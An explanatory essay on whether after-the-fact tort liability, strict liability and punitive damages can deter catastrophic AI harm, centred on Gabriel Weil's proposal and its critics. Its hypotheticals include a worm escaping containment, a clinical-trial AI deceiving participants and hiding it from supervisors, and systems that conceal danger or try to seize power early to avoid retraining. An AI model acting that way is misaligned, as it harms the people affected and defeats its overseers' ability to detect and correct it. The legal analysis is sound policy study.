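# Objections to Liability After the Fact for AI Catastrophes, and the Replies

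## How liability is meant to limit risk, and what is proposed for AI

Some legal scholars, most of them American, want the companies that develop advanced AI to pay for the harm if one of their systems causes a catastrophe. Their examples include a terrorist who builds a biological weapon with a model's help, and a model that carries out a large cyberattack on its own. Lawyers call this *ex post liability* because a court would impose the payment after the harm. It is meant to limit risk by giving companies that expect to pay a reason to be careful beforehand. Critics, many of whom also argue from economics, reply that the threat of liability would not prevent the largest harms, would deter the wrong things, or would work less well than regulation or existing law.

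### What a tort suit is

The relevant branch of law is tort law. A tort is roughly any civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which one private party can sue another. Gabriel Weil, the law professor behind the best-known proposal for AI, defined it this way for a lay audience in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, and gave car crashes, punches and medical malpractice as examples. The plaintiff is the injured person, and the defendant is the person or company she sues. A judge decides questions of law, such as what duty the defendant owed. A jury decides questions of fact, such as whether the defendant broke that duty, and usually decides how much the defendant must pay. American tort law comes mostly from state judges' decisions in individual cases, so there are fifty closely related bodies of it. Legislatures can change the rules by statute.

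One company may train an AI model, another may adapt it to a task and a third may sell it. A plaintiff can sue all of them. Weil says that in most states the plaintiff can collect the whole award from any one defendant, which can then recover their shares from the other defendants. In other states, each defendant owes only the share that matches its own fault.

The default rule is *negligence*. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and anyone who causes harm by failing to take that care must pay for it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that juries hear evidence about what the rest of the industry does, so a company that skipped the usual safety practices is in a weak position. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company's researchers test whether a new model can write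 a computer worm. The worm gets through a hole in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. If the company had failed to take reasonable precautions, the owners of those machines could plausibly win under today's law.

Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Weil's essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, in the magazine *Noema*, gives the classic examples: someone who blasts with dynamite pays a passer-by hit by the rubble, and someone who keeps a pet tiger pays a neighbour it bites. Lawyers call these *abnormally dangerous activities*. When courts decide whether to add an activity to this class, they consider how large its risks are, how far reasonable care can reduce them, how valuable the activity is to society and how common it is. Courts are reluctant to add activities, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that they seldom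 hold a maker strictly liable for a dangerous object that has already left its possession. This limit matters for AI because a developer that publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) no longer controls the model.

There is also products liability, a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules for makers of defective products. It might cover AI models, but no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026). For now, he writes, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

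The first sizeable group of lawsuits over general-purpose AI models is now in the courts, and many concern chatbots and suicide. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him and that the company rushed it to market over the objections of some of its own safety researchers. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly. Courts are used to suits over the death of one person or a few, and the proposals for catastrophic harm try to apply the same liability law to much larger losses.

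A plaintiff who wins receives *compensatory damages*, money to make up for her loss. A jury sometimes adds *punitive damages*, money beyond the loss, to punish the defendant or deter others. Under current law, these are generally available only when the defendant acted with malice or recklessness.

Under *ex ante regulation*, a legislature or an agency requires tests, audits, reports or a licence before anyone is hurt, and it can fine a company that disobeys even if no accident follows. Tort law does not list required steps in this way. In the AXRP interview, Weil counts this as tort law's main advantage, because neither he nor the government has to know which steps would make a system safe. The companies, which have most of the expertise, have to find out. The two approaches can also be used together. Courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, and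 compliance does not usually excuse a defendant unless the legislature has said that it should.

### The economic model

The economic case for liability starts from the *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that produced it. If a customer's use of an AI model injures a stranger, neither the customer nor the developer who sold access bears that harm, so the price does not reflect it and the developer has too little reason to prevent it. The textbook remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it.

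A tax can do this, and most economists would prefer one for carbon dioxide, because a ton does about the same damage wherever it comes from and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that AI is nearly the opposite case. The risk added by a given training run or release is hard to measure in advance, so there is little basis for setting a tax, but an actual injury can more often be traced to a particular system and the company that built it. He admits that the tracing will be imperfect.

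Law-and-economics scholars usually put the argument for liability as a small minimisation problem. A developer spends an amount *x* on care, which might mean testing, safeguards or a delay. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *H*. Society bears both the cost of the care and the expected cost of the accident, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

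*x + p(x)H*.

At that level, the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm (−*p′(x)H* = 1). A developer that never pays for accidents bears only the cost of care, *x*, so its cheapest choice is to spend nothing, or as little as its customers and reputation allow. If it must pay *H* whenever the accident happens, its own expected cost also becomes *x + p(x)H*. Even a purely selfish developer will then choose the level of care that is best for everyone.

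Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening, so the expected harm is $10 million. The developer can spend $4 million to halve that chance, which cuts the expected harm to $5 million. A developer liable for all of the harm would spend the money, because doing so lowers its expected liability by $5 million. If it expects to pay for only half of the harm, perhaps because many victims will never sue, the same precaution saves it only $2.5 million, so the developer would not spend the $4 million.

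In the example, the firm takes the precaution because it expects to have to pay for the harm. No official has to order the precaution, and the court doesn't need to know about it. Weil stresses the role of this expectation, which is why he would prefer that a legislature announce the rules early rather than leave judges to work them out case by case. The model assumes that the firm has a fair idea of *p*, acts on expected costs, and could pay the $10 billion if the harm occurred, but no company could pay for the largest harms.

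A negligence rule can lead the firm to take the same care. Suppose a court would consider it negligent to omit the $4 million precaution. A firm that takes the precaution spends $4 million and owes nothing if the accident happens anyway, while a firm that omits it faces $10 million of expected damages, so the firm takes the precaution. This works whenever the court sets the standard of care at the level that minimises *x + p(x)H*, because a firm that meets the standard bears only *x*, while one that spends less bears the whole sum.

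After the firm has been careful, $5 million of expected harm remains, which the firm bears under strict liability and the victims bear under negligence.

### Care and activity

Who bears that remainder affects how much of a risky activity people do. Economists distinguish the *care level*, how carefully someone does a thing, from the *activity level*, how much of it he does or whether he does it at all. Ramakrishnan, who cites the law-and-economics scholar Steven Shavell on this point, gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is a little prettier than the short one. Every extra mile puts pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find him negligent for choosing that route if he drove carefully. Under strict liability, he would have to pay for any harm he caused even when driving carefully, so he would take the longer route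 only when the view was worth the added risk. Weil makes the same point in *Noema* with an SUV. After a crash, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed so big a car or whether the trip was worth the risk.

In the numerical example, let the release of the model be worth $7 million to the developer, before any spending on care, and nothing to anyone else. Under negligence the developer spends $4 million on the precaution, clears $3 million and goes ahead. Under strict liability it must also reckon with $5 million of expected damages. It would lose $2 million, so it holds the model back, and that is the right decision for society, which would have lost the same $2 million. (Real models benefit many people besides their developers, and once such benefits enter the sum the answer can change.)

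Weil thinks the dangerous choice in AI is mostly of this kind. A developer may do all the standard testing, know that its guardrails will probably fail, and release the model anyway. Someone then breaks the guardrails and runs a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer will probably escape liability, because a negligence court looks for an omitted precaution, and simply not building or releasing the system does not count as one. Where nobody yet knows how to prevent a failure, he argues, the plaintiff has no reasonable precaution to point to.

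Ramakrishnan rejects this as a description of the law. He argues that releasing a model despite a large remaining danger can equally well be described as a lack of care in the business of releasing models, and he finds that description more natural. Pennsylvania's supreme court reasoned this way in 2014, when it held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Juries also receive no instruction on activity levels. Under California's standard instruction, they consider only how a reasonably careful person would have acted. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He found none, and he thinks a defendant who tried this argument would risk punitive damages.

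Ramakrishnan seems to be right about the single decision whether to release a dangerous model. A jury that did the calculation in the example would find the release itself unreasonable, since $7 million of value does not justify $9 million of care and expected harm, and the developer would pay under negligence too. The economic argument for strict liability still holds for decisions that no jury is likely to examine one by one, such as how many experiments to run inside the company or how many copies of a model to operate. It also holds for research. Weil observes that negligence requires the precautions that the field already has, while a strictly liable developer profits from finding new ones. How much this matters depends on how far developers are from safe methods today. Weil thinks they are very far, and that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe.

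### Weil's proposal and its history

The proposal has three main parts. First, training and deploying advanced AI would be subject to strict liability as an abnormally dangerous activity, on the ground that developers are creating powerful systems they do not understand. Second, developers would have to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, or show that they have enough capital to insure themselves. Third, if a smaller accident revealed an *uninsurable risk*, the risk of a harm so large that no company or insurer could pay for it, juries could award punitive damages for that risk. The plaintiff would not have to prove malice or recklessness.

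In Weil's stock example of such an accident, a drug company has an AI system run a clinical trial. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. Some participants suffer terrible side effects and sue. The company can afford to compensate them, but a system that would do this might have caused harm too great for anyone to compensate if it had been more ambitious or more patient. Weil wants the company to be held liable for taking that risk.

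*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, draft of January 13, 2024) first set out the plan. The abstract relies mainly on punitive damages, because most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. It later lists several changes of doctrine to consider, including strict liability, a broad reading of what counts as foreseeable, and counting what a life was worth to the person who lost it, which courts now leave out when they value lost lives. It also lists measures that would need a statute: the insurance requirement, an AI safety fund that would receive part of the punitive damages, and a clear announcement of the rules before the first case arises.

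Weil spent the next two years defending his proposal. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues argued that tort law had an important but subsidiary role, as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives and a supplement to it afterwards. Weil replied that August that liability should be the main instrument, with others used to fill the gaps. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) answered Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school who favoured a federal moratorium on state AI rules, partly because he feared fragmented state liability law. In February 2026, Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) announced a talk by Weil, with an outline that began with strict liability and ended with punitive damages.

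The article is now forthcoming in the 2027 volume of the *Oregon Law Review* as "Closing the AI Accountability Gap: Strict Liability and Punitive Damages for Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Ramakrishnan cites it in that form, along with a July 2026 manuscript, "Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms", which argues specifically for strict liability. Judging by the titles and outlines, the emphasis has moved from punitive damages towards strict liability. An objection that defeats one part of the proposal need not affect the others.

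Weil concedes that some harms would not be covered by any version of the scheme. Nobody could sue over AI interference in an election. One company might publish a model that a rival learns from, leading a third company to rush in response. If the third company's system then hurts someone, the victim has no realistic claim against the first. Companies will also underfund safety research, even if they expect to pay for accidents, because it is a public good. Weil suggests prizes and subsidies to address this.

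Other scholars also propose forms of strict liability. Henson (2024), in *I am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also treats AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, but would pair strict liability with an umbrella insurance scheme like the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 statute that caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident. Weil thinks such a cap would be a mistake for AI, because developers would not have to pay the full damages for the worst outcomes. Matthew Scherer argued in 2016 for strict liability for AI systems that a dedicated agency had not certified as safe. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would hold businesses strictly liable only in some settings, depending on who can reduce the remaining risk and who can insure it. He would exclude AI financial advisers, because a market crash hits everyone at once, which makes the losses hard to insure.

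### The participants and their funding

Weil teaches at Touro University Law Center and is a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, which republished his August 2024 essay. He previously worked on climate policy, including at the White House Council on Environmental Quality, and clearly got his habit of thinking in externalities there. He came to AI through a fellowship that pairs researchers from other fields with AI safety mentors, and he now sits on the board of the organisation that runs it. Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil* reports that he received a grant for a research assistant, travel and other research expenses from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. The Institute for Law & AI's profile, *Prof Gabriel Weil*, lists his posts but no funder.

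The critics hold different views. Ramakrishnan, an associate professor at Yale Law School, defends negligence against strict liability, but he also holds that no liability rule will be enough and that regulation in advance is urgent. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that a broad strict rule could raise insurance costs for the people it is supposed to protect. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply different rules, including negligence, to different kinds of AI harm. Frazier and the policy writer Dean Ball worry about too much liability. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* that strict liability was marginal in the law until mass manufacturing. He adds in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that courts threw out the disclaimers that once protected makers of physical goods,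 while software companies still rely on theirs.

There are fewer statements about funding on this side. In the author's note, Ramakrishnan thanks several dozen people, including Weil, Ball and Geistfeld, but names no funder, which leaves open whether there was one.

### What "speculative" means here

Touro's profile of Weil quotes the news site Vox, which described the danger of human extinction from AI as "necessarily speculative". It is speculative because the catastrophes that the proposals address have not happened, so there is no accident record from which to calculate their frequency, and because informed people disagree about their probability. Weil writes that there is no clear agreement on the size or timing of the risks. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the possibility seriously enough to sign a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction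 from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but the statement did not include an estimate of *p*.

Whether a precaution is worth buying depends heavily on the probability of harm. The $4 million precaution was worth buying because it cut the chance of a $10 billion harm by 0.05 percentage points, an expected saving of $5 million. If the true chances are a tenth of those in the example, the expected saving is only $500,000, and even a fully liable firm would sensibly decline the precaution. If they are ten times higher, the expected saving is $50 million.

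This problem affects strict liability with compensatory damages less, because only the developer has to estimate *p*. The court measures the loss after the accident. A negligence jury needs some estimate of how likely the accident was, and a regulator needs one before any accident has happened. A jury awarding punitive damages for an uninsurable risk perhaps has the hardest task, since it must put a dollar value on a catastrophe that did not occur. Weil replies that this jury will at least have seen a particular system fail in a particular way, which is more than a regulator can know in advance.

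## Harms too large for any company to pay

The economic case for liability assumes that a developer can pay for whatever harm it causes, but critics point out that it can't pay for the largest harms. If an AI system did trillions of dollars of damage, its developer would go bankrupt and most victims would collect little or nothing. After a worse catastrophe there might be no working court, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to sue. Critics also argue that liability does too little to deter such harms. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

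The conclusion about behaviour does more damage to the AI proposals, since their main purpose is to prevent catastrophes. A government could compensate victims from a public fund, but the fund would not make any developer more careful.

### The model with a limit on payment

Economists call a defendant that cannot pay its damages in full *judgment-proof*. In the earlier model, a fully liable developer minimised *x + p(x)H*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Let *A* stand for the firm's assets, meaning everything its owners could lose. When the harm *H* is larger than *A*, the firm can pay only *A*, so it minimises

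*x + p(x)A*.

A firm that can lose no more than its assets, *A*, stops spending on care when the last dollar prevents one dollar of its own expected loss (−*p′(x)A* = 1). That same dollar prevents *H/A* dollars of expected harm to society. If the harm, *H*, is $5 trillion and the firm has $50 billion, *H/A* is 100, so the firm stops when another dollar of care would still prevent about $100 of expected harm.

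Suppose the $5 trillion harm has a 0.1% chance of happening, and a $500 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution cuts society's expected loss by 0.05% of $5 trillion, or $2.5 billion, so it is worth buying. But the firm has only $50 billion to lose, so the precaution cuts its expected loss by only $25 million. A firm that cares only about money would decline. It would still decline if a legislature doubled the damages, because it could not lose more than its $50 billion.

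In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. In his simplest example, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly as he would treat one that would make him liable for $30,000. Such people take too little care, and they do too much of the risky activity because they would pay for only part of the harm. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, only because it can lose no more than its $100 million.

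The corresponding decision for an AI developer is whether to release a model at all. With the precaution, releasing the model in the example costs society $3 billion: $500 million for the precaution and $2.5 billion in remaining expected harm. Leaving aside any benefits to other people, the developer should release the model only if it is worth more than $3 billion to the developer. Under strict liability, however, the $50 billion firm would skip the precaution and expect to pay 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million, so it would release any model that earned it more than that.

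The firm would also be unlikely to buy full insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, the person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

### How much a developer has to lose

A firm worth $50 billion is small compared with today's leading developers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. In the example, the precaution saves a strictly liable firm 0.05% of its assets, so it pays for itself once those assets exceed $1 trillion. OpenAI would therefore decline the precaution at its March valuation, when it would save $426 million, but buy it at $1.4 trillion, when it would save $700 million.

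So critics can't simply assume that liability won't help prevent a catastrophe that causes trillions of dollars in harm. As a developer becomes more valuable, liability gives it a reason to prevent larger harms. This incentive grows until the firm is worth as much as the harm, which is $5 trillion in the example. A firm worth at least that much saves the full $2.5 billion and takes the right amount of care, and additional wealth doesn't change how much care it takes.

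Suppose a $1 billion precaution would lower the chance of a $7 trillion harm by 0.05 percentage points. The precaution would be worth $3.5 billion to society, but only $700 million to a firm worth $1.4 trillion, because the firm can't lose more than it has. The firm would therefore refuse it, although society would gain $2.5 billion after the cost. A larger possible harm would not change the firm's decision. With $50 trillion at stake, the precaution would be worth $25 billion to society and still only $700 million to the firm.

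Using the valuation as *A* also overstates what victims could collect. A valuation is mostly an estimate of future profits, and after a catastrophe the victims could not sell those profits for anything like the price that investors paid the year before. The valuation is more useful for predicting how the developer behaves, because its owners would lose their whole stake if it went bankrupt. But they might lose much of that stake without any lawsuit, if customers left or the government shut the company down. That prospect already gives them a reason to be careful, so liability adds only the threat of losing the value that would otherwise have survived. If the catastrophe also destroyed the courts, liability would add nothing to the reasons the owners share with everyone else for wanting to avoid it.

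### Evidence from oil wells

Shavell's argument is theoretical, and managers might still take care out of conscience, habit or fear for their reputations. Economists have tested the argument in industries where some companies can avoid paying for the damage they cause.

One such industry is oil and gas in Texas. The owner of an exhausted well has to seal, or "plug", it to keep it from contaminating groundwater and leaking methane. This typically costs $20,000 to $180,000 per well, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Between 1996 and 2002, a fifth of Texas operators took in less than about $27,000 a year. An operator of that size could abandon its wells, go bankrupt and leave the state to pay for plugging them.

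In 2001 Texas passed a law that required operators to hold a bond or insurance to cover damage beyond their own assets. From March 2002, each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month that the state regulator had assigned and the firm could not change. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used this staggered start as a natural experiment, comparing firms that already had to comply with otherwise similar firms whose renewal month had not yet come.

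Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* reports that 16.5% of the smallest fifth of firms left the industry in the year before the rule, and 28.3% left in the year it took effect. Among the largest fifth, the share rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%. The appendix also reports that output among the smaller four-fifths of firms fell by about 5% when they became subject to the rule. Departing firms abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards.

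The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market, and that violations of water-protection rules fell among small drillers but not among large ones. This pattern is better evidence than the departures alone, since almost any new fee drives some tiny firms out of business. It also fits Shavell's model, because the large firms already had enough to lose that a rule making firms answerable for more than their own assets gave them little new reason to change.

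Large firms can still get rid of the liability by selling the well. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenues, and that new owners are less likely to plug them. The Texas rule also fell far short of covering the full clean-up cost. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that the state held $565 million in bonds against a projected cost of $37.9 billion.

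### Evidence from toxic waste

The Texas operators were mostly very small and were avoiding a cost they knew would come, while AI developers are large companies facing a cost that will probably never come. A study of industrial pollution is somewhat closer to the developers' situation, because it covers big corporations and liability that might arise years later.

Under the Superfund law of 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency can make the companies responsible for a toxic site pay to clean it up, even after the site has closed. A clean-up costs $43 million on average, and some cost far more. The agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from Asarco. Both companies filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of what it claimed.

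When the polluter is a subsidiary that can't pay, the agency may try to collect from the parent company. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when it could. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others did so only in exceptional cases, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. The ruling gave parent companies better protection for plants in regions where courts had used those tests, and changed little elsewhere.

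Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two groups of plants between 1994 and 2003, using data on 6,953 parent companies. They controlled for the parent, in effect comparing plants that belonged to the same company but were in different court districts. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes meant to reduce pollution. Neither output nor employment changed measurably, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care rather than because they produced more.

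The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries closer to insolvency. This supports the judgment-proof explanation in particular, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay. Akey and Appel point out that the ruling may also have made the agency less willing to pursue nearly insolvent polluters, in which case weaker enforcement caused some of the extra pollution. The plants report their own emissions, though the agency audits them and can fine a company for false reports.

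An increase of 5–9% is moderate, but the ruling removed only one way to recover money from the parent company, and separate rules on waste disposal stayed in force throughout. The sums were also far smaller than they would be in an AI catastrophe, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

The pollution study shows that, for AI, *A* depends on company structure as well as wealth. Several leading developers have close partnerships with richer companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, as Ramakrishnan notes. But the law ordinarily protects a company's shareholders, including corporate ones, from paying its damages. A developer could also put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

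In both studies, companies took more care when they had more to lose, which supports the basic claim of those who want to use liability to prevent harm. But the incentive stops growing once the potential damages exceed a company's assets.

### Whether negligence does better

Ramakrishnan argues that insolvency weakens a developer's incentives less under negligence than under strict liability. In Shavell's model, this is because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, while under strict liability taking care only makes the firm less likely to have to pay.

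Suppose that, in the example, a court would consider it negligent to omit the $500 million precaution. A firm that omits it expects to lose 0.1% of its assets, and a firm that takes it expects to lose nothing, so the precaution pays for itself once the firm is worth $500 billion, half the $1 trillion threshold under strict liability. OpenAI, at its March valuation of $852 billion, would have bought the precaution under negligence and declined it under strict liability. The $50 billion firm would decline it under both rules, since even under negligence it would save only $50 million.

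This assumes that courts never make mistakes. Suppose a court finds a careless developer negligent 80% of the time and wrongly finds a careful one negligent 20% of the time. The precaution then lowers the firm's expected liability from 0.08% of its assets to 0.01%, and the threshold rises to about $714 billion. If the court were 50% likely to find either developer negligent, the threshold would be $2 trillion, twice the figure for strict liability. Ramakrishnan accepts that the insolvency problem remains severe under negligence because of litigation costs, legal uncertainty and courts' mistakes. The advantage he claims for negligence is therefore greatest where everybody agrees what a careful developer would do, and frontier AI has few such standards.

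A more technical challenge concerns Shavell's treatment of care as effort, which leaves the firm's assets untouched. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper on his model, concludes that if care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence does. One effect of spending money on care is that a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost that money anyway, so part of the care costs its owners nothing. Shavell knew that such spending leaves a firm with less to pay in damages, but he thought the effect was unimportant. He seems to be right for a rare catastrophe. With a 0.1% chance of an accident, this correction lowers the strict-liability threshold in the example from $1 trillion to $999.5 billion and leaves the negligence threshold at $500 billion.

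Ramakrishnan's claim holds for a rich developer facing competent courts, but it is much weaker when the developer's assets are tiny compared with the harm, or when no courts would be operating after the catastrophe.

### Gambling to stay solvent

Ramakrishnan also argues that liability could make a developer more reckless after it has caused a disaster. If the developer expects to owe more than it can pay, its owners have almost nothing left to lose. Years may pass before the final judgment, and in that time they may favour a risky project with a small chance of earning enough to cover the damages. Finance scholars call this *gambling for resurrection*.

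A hypothetical developer worth $50 billion could spend $30 billion rushing out a new model that has a 20% chance of bringing in $100 billion and otherwise brings in nothing. On average the project loses $10 billion, so the owners would normally refuse it. But if the developer is certain to owe $60 billion for an earlier accident, the owners will end up with nothing unless they gamble. If the gamble succeeds, the developer has $120 billion and keeps $60 billion after paying the damages. A 20% chance of that is worth $12 billion to the owners, so they gamble. If the gamble fails, the victims of the first accident share $20 billion instead of $50 billion. And if the rushed model causes a second disaster, the owners are no worse off than if they had not gambled.

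Ramakrishnan worries that AI companies, which are already racing to build systems far more capable than people, might race faster if they were in financial trouble. He thinks a negligence standard would reduce the danger somewhat, both because the developer would be less likely to owe the damages and because further reckless behaviour would look bad to the jury in the first case. He also thinks a developer that expected a government rescue would have less reason to gamble, though the executives and directors who make its decisions could still lose their wealth and status if the company failed.

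The evidence on whether troubled companies take such risks is mixed. Akey and Appel list several studies on each side, including Eisdorfer (2008), which finds such risk-taking, and Andrade and Kaplan (1998), which does not. In their own data, the rise in pollution came mainly from companies that were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Akey and Appel suggest that these companies cut spending on pollution control to free up cash for more urgent needs. Cutting spending is a milder response than staking the company on a new venture, but it is still dangerous if an AI developer cuts spending on safety testing.

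This could happen, though nobody has shown that it would be common. A developer that had borrowed too much would face the same temptation, so the problem isn't unique to tort damages. Damages would create it only after a disaster large enough to ruin the company but small enough that the courts still worked.

### What the advocates concede

Weil accepts the core of the objection and does not claim that suing the developer afterwards would deal with harms of this size. He instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, and punitive damages for smaller accidents. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also examined such insurance as a remedy for judgment-proof firms.

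## Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil proposes making developers pay punitive damages after a smaller accident, when they can still afford to, for having risked an uninsurable catastrophe. A developer that expected such an award would have a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe, even though it would never pay for the catastrophe itself.

An older argument for punitive damages, which Daniel Filan brought up when he interviewed Weil for AXRP, uses similar reasoning. Suppose a company does equal harm to four people, and only one of them can prove who did it. Ordinary compensation then covers a quarter of the harm, so the company takes too little care. The law-and-economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell, whose work Weil's paper cites, propose multiplying the damages, in this case by four. Weil extends the argument to harms that go unpaid because they are too large. His version is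 harder to apply because the jury has to value an event that never happened, rather than injuries that other people actually suffered.

### The formula

Weil sets out the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wants a developer to expect to pay about as much as the harm it expects to cause. The punitive damages for one plaintiff, *S*, are

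*S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)*.

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes for which nobody could practically collect damages. For each catastrophe, this is its probability multiplied by its size.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total payable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct, so *CP/CT* is the plaintiff's share of it.
- *EP* is an elasticity. It measures how far the uninsurable risk falls, in percentage terms, when precautions reduce the plaintiff's expected injury by 1%.
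- *EA* is the average of that elasticity over all the payable harms.

It is uncertain how large a loss must be to count towards *N*. Weil believes insurance policies now reach about $10 billion, though his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and let developers raise it by showing that they could buy more insurance. If a developer could insure itself for $100 billion, compensatory damages would cover harms up to that amount, and only larger harms would count towards *N*.

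Suppose a deployment has a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, or about a million deaths at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. The expected uninsurable loss, *N*, is 1/100,000 of $10 trillion, or $100 million. The expected payable harm, *CT*, is 1% of $100 million, or $1 million. If the accident happens and all its victims sue together, *CP* is $100 million, which is 100 times *CT*. With only one kind of accident, *EP/EA* is 1. The punitive award is therefore $100 million × 100, or $10 billion, which is 100 times the compensatory damages.

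The award is so large because the developer has only a 1% chance of paying it. Before deployment, the developer's expected payment is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, which equals the expected uninsurable loss it is imposing on everyone else. If $30 million of safety research would halve the chance of the catastrophe, the award would fall to $5 billion and the expected payment to $50 million. The research would therefore be worth buying even if it did nothing to prevent the smaller accident.

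Weil's post is inconsistent about *CT*. It defines *CT* as expected harm but later suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. With the second reading, both *CT* and the award in the example would be only $100 million. A developer with a 1% chance of paying that award would expect to pay $1 million for a $100 million risk. The two readings give similar results for a system that causes many small injuries, since the actual harm will be close to the expected harm. For a rare accident, only expected harm serves Weil's purpose, and the jury must then estimate the chances of both the small accident and the catastrophe.

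The elasticities matter when a system can cause several kinds of accident. *EP* is 1 if precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%. Developers will work hardest to prevent the accidents that cost them most, so Weil wants the largest awards to follow accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely.

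Suppose the 1% chance of an accident in the example is made up of a 0.5% chance of a billing error and a 0.5% chance that the system deceives people and injures them. Each would do $100 million of harm. If *EP* is 0.1 for the error and 0.9 for the deception, the average, *EA*, is 0.5. The punitive award is then $2 billion after a billing error and $18 billion after a deception. The developer still expects to pay $100 million in total, but $90 million of this comes from the risk of deception.

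### When no small accident comes first

The scheme depends on there likely being an accident whose damages the developer can pay before there is a catastrophe. In the AXRP interview, Filan worried about highly capable systems that either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. A jury would never hear a case about such a system, so its developer would expect to pay no damages.

Weil replies that a few cases would be enough. If a statute announced the rule beforehand, even those might be unnecessary, because developers would expect to be sued and act accordingly. He also thinks that dangerous systems may well reveal themselves. A system might care only about finishing its present task and not mind being caught later. Another might try to seize power too early because it expected its developer to retrain it and change its goals. Its attempt could fail but still hurt someone.

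These scenarios are plausible, but nobody knows how often they would happen. Weil accepts this, and says that if developers can be confident that a certain kind of catastrophe will come without warning, other policies will have to deal with it. He has also written that he isn't sure any politically viable policy would do much about such risks.

The small accident also has to be likely enough that the developer can pay the award. The award equals the expected uninsurable loss divided by the chance of the small accident, so it grows as the small accident becomes rarer. A developer worth $1.4 trillion can pay the award for the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe only if the small accident is at least seven times as likely as the catastrophe. For a $50 billion developer, it must be at least 200 times as likely. In the example it is 1,000 times as likely, so either developer could pay the $10 billion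 award.

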